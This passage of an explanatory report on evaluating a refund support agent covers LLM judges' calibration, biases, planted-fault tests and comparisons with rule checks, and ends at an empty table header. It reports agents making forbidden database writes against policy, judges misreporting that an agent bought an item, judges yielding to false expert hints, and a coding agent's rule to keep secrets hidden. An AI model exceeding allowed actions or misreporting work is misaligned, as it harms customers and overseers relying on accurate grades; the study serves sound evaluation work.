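Models may also answer "unknown" too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions that models had answered with "unknown" and removed that option. The models then got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. These models were answering questions rather than grading, but a shop should still count how often its judge answers "unknown" and have someone read those transcripts.

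### Panels of judges

A team can ask several models to vote, hoping that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. They judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is roughly

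*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here it was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Peng and colleagues found less overlap between judges' errors on agent outputs. On average, two of the three leading judges shared 16% of their combined errors on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts. That is still more than chance would produce. If two judges each erred independently on 10% of criteria, they would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

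A majority vote also works badly if most judges are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study of feedback on school students' programs, judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. The paper proposes a *minority veto*, which rejects an output if even a few judges reject it. For the refund agent, this could suit the criterion on false promises, where a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm.

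Repeating one judge is a cheaper option, but it removes only random variation. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a given criterion, a majority of three independent votes is right about 90% of the time. If the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 22% of the time. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes, and one judge did worse with nine votes than with a single vote.

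### Calibrating the judge

*Calibration* here means comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels and adjusting the judge until its errors are acceptable. The shop could collect 200 transcripts and have two staff members independently label each one on every criterion, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They would then discuss their disagreements and agree on final labels.

The team next divides the transcripts into two halves, keeping all trials of the same task together so that near-copies don't end up in both. It uses the first half to improve the judge's prompt, for example by clarifying a criterion or adding labelled examples. It then stops changing the prompt and runs the judge once on the second half, the *held-out* set, to measure the judge's error rates. If the team changes the prompt after seeing those results, it needs new held-out transcripts, because the old ones have influenced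 the prompt.

Labelled examples don't always help. In a test on chemistry exams, Rao and Callison-Burch added five to the prompt, and the judge's accuracy on 819 held-out decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 new errors. Instructions can also have opposite effects on different models. When Peng and colleagues instructed judges to require explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on coding transcripts and Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. The shop therefore needs to repeat the calibration when it changes the judge model.

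Suppose staff labelled 10 of the 100 held-out transcripts as faulty. The judge catches four of these and wrongly flags two good ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Good | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

*Agreement* is the share of transcripts on which the judge and the staff gave the same verdict. Here it is (4 + 88) / 100, or 92%, which is only slightly higher than the 90% that a judge would reach by accepting every transcript.

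*Recall of faults* is the share of faulty transcripts that the judge flagged, here 4 of 10, or 40%. The other six are false passes. *Specificity* is the share of good transcripts that it accepted, here 88 of 90, or about 98%. Some papers reverse these terms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a correct response as the positive case, so it would report a sensitivity (recall) of about 98% and a specificity of 40% for the same judge. Evaluators can also use these two rates to correct the agent's measured pass rate for the judge's errors.

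*Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.92, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the judge and the staff flagged transcripts at their actual rates, 6% and 10%, but independently of each other. Both would flag 0.6% of transcripts and both would accept 84.6%, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.852 and kappa is 0.068 / 0.148, or about 0.46. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that accepts everything.

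Kappa depends heavily on how common faults are. The judge in *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial language models, agreed with a person about as often, 91.4% of the time, but its kappa was 0.83. These figures imply an expected chance agreement of about 49%, so accepted and rejected answers must have been much more evenly balanced.

Neither agreement nor kappa shows which kind of error a judge makes. If the shop's judge had caught all ten faults and wrongly flagged eight good transcripts, agreement would still be 92%, but the judge would be much better for a release gate. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) describes a strict judge that agreed with people on only 78% of 292 solutions. It rejected all 111 bad solutions, but also 64 of the 181 good ones. Other judges are far too lenient, so the shop has to measure both error rates for its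 own.

Ten faults are too few to estimate recall precisely. With four caught out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%. With 20 caught out of 50, it would run from about 28% to 54%. The shop can get more faults by adding known failures to the sample, but agreement and kappa will then no longer describe ordinary traffic. Faults the team plants may also be easier to spot than real ones.

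### Why human labels are uncertain

All these measures depend on the staff's labels being correct. If the judge's two false alarms turned out to be real faults, its recall would rise from 40% to 50%.

Experts often disagree. In *PRBench* (2025), which grades answers to professional questions, agreement between two experts had a kappa of 0.59, and the three LLM judges' average kappas with the experts ranged from 0.54 to 0.61. Peng and colleagues' labellers agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.81, but the researchers had first removed ambiguous criteria and trained the labellers.

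Combining several people's ratings into one label hides this disagreement. In *FinTrace* (2026), a judge's ratings of the quality of final answers agreed more closely with the human consensus (0.72) than people's ratings agreed with each other (0.57). That doesn't show the judge was better than a person, because a consensus averages out individual quirks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairer comparison, which holds out one person's ratings and compares both that person and the judge with the rest of the panel, separately for items where people mostly agreed and items where they didn't.

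People also change their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use a tool that helped them write criteria and grade a model's outputs. The model's task was to extract names and other entities from tweets. Some developers added criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and some reinterpreted the ones they had. Two at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this *criteria drift* and conclude that people can't fully define their criteria before they have seen outputs.

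*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria, but asks whether they were discovering what they wanted or just reacting to the outputs they saw. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), researchers also changed a criterion while reviewing a judge that decides whether an agent has declined to act. They realised that an agent that blocks the risky step but completes the safe ones should count as declining, and revised the judge. The revised judge disagreed with the majority of three human labellers on only 4 of 200 responses.

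The shop should plan for some drift. Staff could read a few dozen transcripts before writing the rubric, and relabel earlier transcripts whenever they change a criterion. If the held-out transcripts prompt the change, staff need a fresh set for the final measurement. Otherwise they may fit both the rubric and the judge to the same examples.

### Judges that can use tools

An ordinary judge can only compare the agent's claims with the material in its prompt, but an *agent-as-a-judge* can call tools to check them. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that a replacement jacket is in stock without checking. The transcript contains no evidence either way, but a judge with access to the test database could look up the stock level. It could also run code to count the days since delivery.

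Anthropic describes a similar approach at Bolt, whose agent builds apps. Bolt tests the finished apps with agents that operate a web browser, alongside code checks and ordinary LLM judges. Browser agents suit apps because a tester may have to click through several screens to find a fault.

For the refund agent, the extra tools are less often worth adding, because code can look up a fact faster and more reliably when the team already knows which one to check. A judge with tools is more useful for checking claims that nobody anticipated. It should have read-only access to a copy of the database saved at the end of the trial, so it can't change the outcome it is grading. Its tool calls can also go wrong, so the team should calibrate it on held-out transcripts, like any other judge, and read its tool calls as well as its verdicts.

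## Controlled experiments on judge errors

Calibration shows how often a judge makes mistakes on one team's transcripts, but not what causes them. To find causes, researchers run controlled experiments in which they swap the order of two replies, say, or change one step of a transcript, and check whether the verdict changes when, and only when, it should.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the use of LLM judges to MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. Research on early judges described three biases. When comparing two answers, judges tended to favor the one in a particular position, the longer one, or the one their own model had written. Position bias persists in some models, length bias now seems small, and researchers disagree about how much of the self-preference is real.

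### Position and length

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers that experts compared. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is better than the other.

To measure position bias, the researchers showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders. A judge without position bias would pick each position equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 deviated from an even split by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also highly repeatable, with test–retest reliabilities of 0.988 and 0.992, where 1 is perfect. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, so a team can't detect this bias just by rerunning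 its judge on the same inputs.

Position bias can't affect a judge that grades one reply at a time, as with the late-return rubric. If the shop compares replies from two versions of its agent, it should show the judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Verdicts change more often on hard material. For the median judge, swapping the answers changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

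On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap was 34 to 41 points for every judge. The chance correction, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time. If chance agreement were one in three, as the paper estimates, its kappa would be about 0.77, but it was 0.51. Ties probably account for much of the rest, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. On RewardBench, where one answer is always better, the average gap was only 10 points. The judges may be fairly good at picking the better of two unequal answers but poor at recognising equal ones, which would fit the reluctance to call ties that Tripathi and colleagues observed.

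A judge's rank on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

To measure length bias, Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in the answers' lengths with the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, far less than studies of older models would suggest. The researchers caution that they used a single set of instructions, and they switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. The correlation is also an indirect measure of length bias, because longer answers may differ in quality.

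*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested length bias more directly by padding good answers with repeated sentences, so the longer answer was always worse. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. These figures are very rough because the test used only ten original answers per language, but a shop that serves customers in several languages should calibrate its judge in each.

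### Preference for a model's own output

Self-preference matters most when a team is considering a different model. If the shop used Claude as the judge and wanted to switch its agent from Claude to GPT, a judge that favored Claude could make the change look like a regression.

Judges can still favor their own outputs when they grade yes-or-no criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that code can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or a program passes a certain test. They measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tests, most judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5's verdicts were 97%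 accurate overall, so it made few such errors, but they were heavily concentrated on its own programs. On simple writing instructions, only two judges had ratios significantly above 1.

Pombal and colleagues also used medical chatbot criteria that require more judgment. After an adjustment for general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. This is a problem for a shop, because tone is one of the main things it needs a judge to assess. In the test on writing instructions, a panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

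Some of the self-preference measured in earlier studies was probably a measurement error. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to recognize the better answer, so it may pick its own even if it has no bias toward its own work. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks that answer just as often, its choice doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

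Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some models still showed a clear bias. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more than in the control. Most of the models in the study are now old, and all the judges compared pairs of answers. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the GPT-5 result either. When Pombal and colleagues split the programs into four groups by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three groups and fell to 0 in the easiest.

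Three studies of agents suggest that judges favor their own model family, though the evidence varies in strength. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) is the closest to the refund agent, since its agents handle customer complaints. All four of its judges favored their own family, GPT-5 the least. In *GAUGE* (2026), a judge based on Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than one based on GPT-5.5 did, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents on a seven-point scale. A comparison of two judges can't show which one is biased, and these two ranked the agents in nearly the same order. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test on scientific requests, Grok 4.5 showed almost no self-preference. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a sibling model second of nine, while the two other judges ranked it fourth, but they may have disagreed about quality for reasons other than self-preference.

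If the shop changes only the agent's prompt, any self-preference affects both versions about equally and should mostly cancel out. Before switching to another company's model, the shop should add a judge from a third company.

### Planted faults and paired discrimination

To test whether judges notice faults in a transcript, researchers can plant the faults themselves. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk that closely resembles the shop's refund agent. Its seven tools include ones that look up an order, check eligibility, issue a refund and escalate. A fixed script handles every request correctly. A program then changes one step of a correct run and replays the edited tool calls, so that the tool results match what the agent did. This gave 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, alongside 100 clean runs. Nobody had to label the runs, because the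 program had inserted each fault at a known step.

Mohammadi had two judges, both running Qwen2.5-14B, evaluate the transcripts. One received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and had to decide whether the reply resolved the request. The other received every step and had to check each one against the shop's procedure.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge flags | Step-checking judge flags |
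|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | no | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | no | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | no | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before acting | yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (100 clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

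The reply-only judge could not detect the first four types of fault, because in each the reply was identical to the one in the clean run. It flagged a good share of these runs, but it flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often.

*Paired discrimination* is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. Suppose the shop takes ten correct refunds and makes a faulty copy of each by deleting the `check_eligibility` call. A judge that reads only the replies flags four of the ten copies, so its recall is 40%. It also flags the originals of those four, because their replies are the same, so its paired discrimination is 0. A second judge reads the tool calls and flags nine copies and one original. Its recall is 90% and its paired discrimination is 80 percentage points.

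Comparing each faulty run with its own original works better than subtracting the overall false-alarm rate, because the reply-only judge's false-alarm rate varied with the type of request. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated because the return was late, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The eligibility check could be missing only in runs that ended in a refund, which the judge often flagged even when they were clean. This explains why it flagged 74% of the refunds without the check and only 33% of all clean runs, a difference of 41 points that could be mistaken for a real ability to detect the missing check.

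Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, its recall on the first four types fell to between 20% and 26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero.

Recall can be misleading on its own. A third judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also told to check every step, and it flagged 99% of the faulty runs, more than any other judge. But it also flagged all 100 clean runs. Its F1 score was still 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

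### What the step-checking judge missed

The step-checking judge and the reply-only judge differed in both their input and their instructions, so Mohammadi also tested the other two combinations. A judge told to check the steps but shown only the reply did no better than the reply-only judge on the four error types that leave the reply unchanged. A judge shown every step but told to assess only the reply scored 69 points for paired discrimination on these errors, compared with 100 for the full step-checking judge. It caught every refund without an eligibility check and every wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The shop therefore has to both show its judge the transcript and tell it to check each step.

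The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of the shop's runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

The judge caught only 9 of 50 invented promises, which are among the worst things a refund agent can say. The program had added one of four fixed sentences to each reply. The judge caught the one about an apology voucher all eight times, but caught the other three only once in total across 42 runs. In one miss, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, confirmed that the agent had followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and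 accepted it.

Running the judge three times and taking a majority vote didn't help. It took three times as long and missed 42 of the 50 promises. In 32 of those cases, none of the three samples flagged the run. A separate judge that checks only whether tool results support the reply might do better, but Mohammadi didn't test one. The shop's rubric already treats false promises as a separate criterion. The team should test that criterion with promises planted in many different wordings, because a judge that recognises one wording may miss another.

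Code caught the expensive faults at least as well as the judge did. Mohammadi's eight-rule checker caught every refund without an eligibility check and every wrong amount, but it missed every repeated lookup and every invented promise. A ninth rule, which required the script's exact order of calls, caught all the repeated lookups. However, when a real model ran the support desk, that rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed.

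### False hints to judges that use tools

A judge with tools could avoid some of these mistakes by checking the agent's claims against the database, but it can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges on file, database, web-search and programming tasks. Each judge could run code or queries and inspect what the agent had produced.

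The researchers first ran each judge three times on a transcript and took the majority verdict. They then added a note to the prompt saying a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict, and ran the judge three more times. Depending on the judge and dataset, the false note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. A few of these might have changed anyway, since judges vary between runs, but the majority votes should keep that number small.

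In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge queried the database, found all 200 records and passed the run. With the note, the judge ran similar queries, found the same records and wrote that the migration seemed to have succeeded, but deferred to the expert and failed the run. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too early. The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they investigated longer, so telling them to investigate more probably wouldn't solve the problem.

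In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, notes that asserted a fault had much more effect than notes that asked the judge to check for one. Notes also had more effect when they gave an expert's opinion rather than another LLM judge's, and when they said "definitely" rather than "might". But even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

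Adding a line that told Sonnet 4.6 to ignore earlier reviews and reach its own conclusion cut the harmful changes from 18% to 5%. It also cut the helpful ones, where a true note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. That loss may matter less than it seems, because only about a third of the helpful changes came from a better investigation. The researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against other hints.

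A release pipeline can easily create such hints. The shop might run a cheap judge first and pass its verdict to a more expensive one, or mention in the prompt that the tool-call check failed. It is safer to give each judge only the evidence and combine the verdicts in code. If the shop wants a judge to investigate a suspected fault, it should ask whether the agent checked eligibility rather than say it didn't.

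### Planted faults and real ones

Planted faults show whether a judge can catch a certain kind of fault, but not how common that fault is. Mohammadi planted 50 faults of each type, and the step-checking judge's overall recall of 86% depends on that equal mix. If invented promises were the agent's only fault, the judge's recall would be 18%.

To see which faults occur naturally, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B run the support desk 60 times. The rule checker and an outcome check identified 13 faulty runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. These checks can't detect repeated lookups or invented promises, so the agent may have made those errors too. None of its replies matched the script's word for word, whereas two thirds of the planted faults had left the script's reply unchanged.

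The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13 faulty runs, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in a repeat of the main experiment. The planted stops were easier to spot because in those runs the agent told the customer it was still looking into the request. In the seven runs the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then gave an answer that sounded final.

The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but also 18 of the 47 others, compared with 4 of those 47 for the step-checking judge. The share of faulty runs flagged exceeded the share of other runs flagged by 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge, so the step-checking judge no longer had the large advantage it showed on planted faults. With 13 faults, and the same model acting as both agent and judge, this is weak evidence about which judge is better,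 but it is a good reason not to choose a judge on planted faults alone. The shop could use planted faults to test the judge on errors that are too rare to collect, such as a refund on someone else's order, and estimate its overall error rates from real transcripts.

RuVerBench, the set of labelled criteria from Peng and colleagues, uses model outputs with no planted faults. The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the kind of criterion. On coding transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 88% on criteria about planning but only 72% on tool use, where GPT-5.4 reached 90%. On research reports, judges had more trouble with logic and facts than with format.

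In one case, based on a real transcript, a user asked a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent's hidden instructions told it never to reveal secrets or mention that rule. It refused but cited the rule. The judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, and answered yes because the agent had kept the key secret. As with the invented promises, the judge approved of the agent's main decision and missed a fault in its explanation.

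Judges also differ in strictness, and the same judge can be strict on one kind of material and lenient on another. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 often accepted partial reasoning, while Opus was strict about facts and formatting. RuVerBench leaves out ambiguous criteria, so judges may do somewhat worse on a typical rubric.

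## Different graders compared on the same agent runs

Controlled experiments show which faults a grader misses, but a team also needs to know which grader to trust when two disagree about a real run. If the refund agent politely grants a refund on the jacket that arrived 41 days ago, the state check fails the run, but a judge might pass it. Im measured how often graders disagree like this by applying four graders to the same 2,160 conversations, then had two people label 120 of the conversations.

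### Four graders and three questions for people

The conversations came from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each acted as the agent on 90 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times in each of four set-ups, one plain and three with safeguards that reviewed the agent's database changes.

One grader was the benchmark's state check. Another was an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which received the transcript and the tool calls but not the correct answer or the company's policy. Teams often grade live conversations this way because those conversations have no prewritten correct answer. Im also ran the same judge with the policy in its prompt.

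The fourth grader is a simple rule that makes no model calls. It passes a run if the agent made a *write*, meaning a change to the database, when the task called for one, or made none when the task called for none. For the 41-day-old jacket, the task calls for no write, so any refund fails the run. For the 20-day-old jacket, the run fails if the agent changes nothing. A write in a task that calls for none is a *forbidden write*, which Im calls a premature commitment.

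The two people answered three yes-or-no questions about each run:

- **Task.** Did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly turn down one that was not legitimate?
- **Policy.** Did the agent comply with the company's policy?
- **Commitment.** Did the agent change data when it should have, and leave it alone when it should not?

An agent that gets the customer's confirmation and then changes the wrong item complies with the policy but fails on the other two questions. The annotators worked separately, without seeing the graders' verdicts or the benchmark's answers, and later met to settle their disagreements. The 120 runs were not a simple random sample, so Im weighted them to estimate results for all 2,160.

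### A consistent judge that passed almost everything

When the judge graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed (92.3%), and failed only 17 that the state check passed. It passed about 96% of all runs, which largely explains its consistency.

The human labels help show which grader was wrong. The table gives each grader's percentage agreement with those labels. The last two columns split the errors on the task question into false passes and false fails, each as a share of all runs. The bottom row shows how a grader that passed every run would have scored.

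| Grader | Task | Policy | Commitment | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 81.8 | 65.3 | 75.8 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Judge | 58.4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 39.9 | 1.8 |
| Judge with policy | 62.2 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| Expected-write rule | 76.6 | 59.5 | 70.8 | 21.6 | 1.9 |
| Pass every run | 56.8 | 68.8 | 55.6 | 43.2 | 0.0 |

On the task question, the judge did only slightly better than a grader that passes every run. Adding the policy raised the judge's agreement by about four points. On the policy question, no grader did better than one that passes every run.

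Missing text doesn't explain the judge's leniency. To keep the prompt short, Im had shortened long tool results and cut the middle out of long transcripts, which affected 57 of the 120 labelled runs. When the judge was given the full text, its agreement with people changed by two points at most.

The state check also made mistakes, mostly by failing runs that people considered correct. Some of these mistakes may come from unclear tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* points out that even in the revised benchmark, τ³-bench, two tasks that depend on the same policy clause have opposite answers, one permitting a workaround and the other refusing it.

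### What the expected-write rule catches

The annotators confirmed a forbidden write in 11 of the 120 runs. In a typical case, a customer asks to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel, the agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. Without full transcripts, the judge passed all 11 runs, whether or not it had the policy. With full transcripts, it passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it. The state check and the expected-write rule failed all 11.

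The rule's perfect score was guaranteed by how Im selected the 11 runs. Im counted a run only if the annotators rejected the commitment decision and the agent had made a write that the benchmark did not expect, and the rule fails every such write. The 53 runs in which the annotators judged the commitment decision wrong for any reason are a fairer test. The state check failed 40 of these, the rule failed 24, and the judge failed between 6 and 9, depending on its input. The rule also wrongly failed 6 of the 67 runs with a correct decision.

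Of the 29 bad runs the rule missed, 25 contained an expected write with the wrong content or timing. For the refund agent, the rule would accept a refund of 800 dollars instead of 80. It would also accept a refund to a customer who disputes a late return, because the task expects a write (the escalation) and the agent made one (the refund). The shop could fix the second problem by recording separately, for each task, whether it expects a refund and whether it expects an escalation.

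The rule's main advantage is that it needs only one yes-or-no answer per task, which is much less work than specifying the whole final database. Im suggests that a company could set these answers by type of request and apply the rule to stored transcripts of live conversations. For refunds, the right answer also depends on the delivery date, so the shop could run `check_eligibility` on each order to find out whether the rule should expect a refund.

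How much the rule finds depends on the tasks. Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8% of retail runs. Im thinks this may be because relatively few retail tasks require a refusal. This is another reason for the shop to include many late returns in its test suite.

The safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. In one retail run, a model that reviewed proposed changes blocked a legitimate one because it could not confirm the order's status. The status appeared 950 characters into a tool result, but the software had passed the reviewer only the first 800. A team should check what text its reviewer or judge receives before blaming the model.

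### A stronger judge, with and without the policy

Im also had two stronger models grade the 120 labelled runs, using the full transcripts. The next table shows each grader's agreement with people on the task question, how many forbidden writes it passed, and how many it failed of the 55 runs that people judged correct on all three questions.

| Grader | Task agreement (%) | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
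|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0 | 0 | 40 |
| Expected-write rule | 76.6 | 0 | 2 |
| State check | 81.8 | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the smaller judges, but it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 correct runs, so a release gate that relied on it would reject most correct runs. No judge did significantly better than the expected-write rule on the task or commitment question, but there were too few runs to show that the rule is as good as GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy.

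Im concludes that the policy made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter without making it better at telling good runs from bad ones. However, some of the 40 rejections may be defensible. The annotators had agreed to count a run as compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made mistakes and corrected them. A judge that takes the policy literally could reject such a run because the agent skipped a check. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gave a judge the policy, the correct answers and full τ-bench transcripts, and reported procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had passed. That range also depends on an LLM judge. If the shop's judge behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol, staff would need to read some of the rejected transcripts to find out whether the judge or the agent was wrong.

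### How far Im's results apply

The study used two domains of one benchmark. Both agents were models from April 2025, and a current agent would probably fail less often and in different ways. All the judges came from OpenAI. The rates are also imprecise because there were only 11 forbidden writes. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11, which is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%.

One of the two annotators was Im, who had designed the expected-write rule, and the other was a colleague at the same company. On policy compliance, they agreed on 65% of runs at first and on 74% after meeting to clarify the criterion, but kappa was only about 0.31 both times. The study therefore can't show which grader judges compliance best. The task labels are more reliable, with a kappa of 0.69. The main results on the task and commitment questions also held when Im left out every label the annotators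 had settled in the meeting.

### Rules that reject successful runs

In Im's study, the state check agreed with people far more often than the main judge did. An earlier study, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based graders against expert labels for 1,302 runs by agents that use a web browser. The rule-based graders accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule required exactly "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that gave the right answer.

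The judges had the opposite problem, and at least 30% of the runs that each one accepted were failures. In one task, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but a judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

These errors can change which agent looks better. On the WebArena tasks, experts found that a GPT-4o agent succeeded 42.3% of the time and a Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. Both automatic graders ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher. The rule-based grader scored the GPT-4o agent at 25.6% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent at 29.5%, while a GPT-4o judge scored them at 50.0% and 52.6%.

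*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 931 runs by agents that operate phone apps. It tested six judging methods with five models each, and the judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of the runs. The more elaborate methods were not worth their cost, because none was ever significantly more accurate than a plain prompt with up to 48 screenshots.

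Whether a judge was too strict or too lenient depended on the model. The researchers looked at runs that at least four of five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were false fails. The judge often relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were false passes. This judge tended to overlook conditions, such as a request for the *nearest* parking lot, or to pass half-finished work.

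Combining the six methods by vote lets a team choose whether to reject fewer successful runs or accept fewer failed ones. With GPT-5-mini, requiring at least three votes accepted 93.3% of the successful runs, and 90.0% of the accepted runs had succeeded. Requiring five votes accepted only 67.4% of the successful runs, but 95.1% of the accepted runs had succeeded.

The next table compares the three studies using the same measures. False passes lower the figures in the first results column, and false fails lower those in the second. The phone figures cover only the tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark with its own rule-based checker. The customer-service figures are calculated from Im's error rates on the task question.

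| Runs | Grader | Accepted runs that had succeeded (%) | Successful runs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
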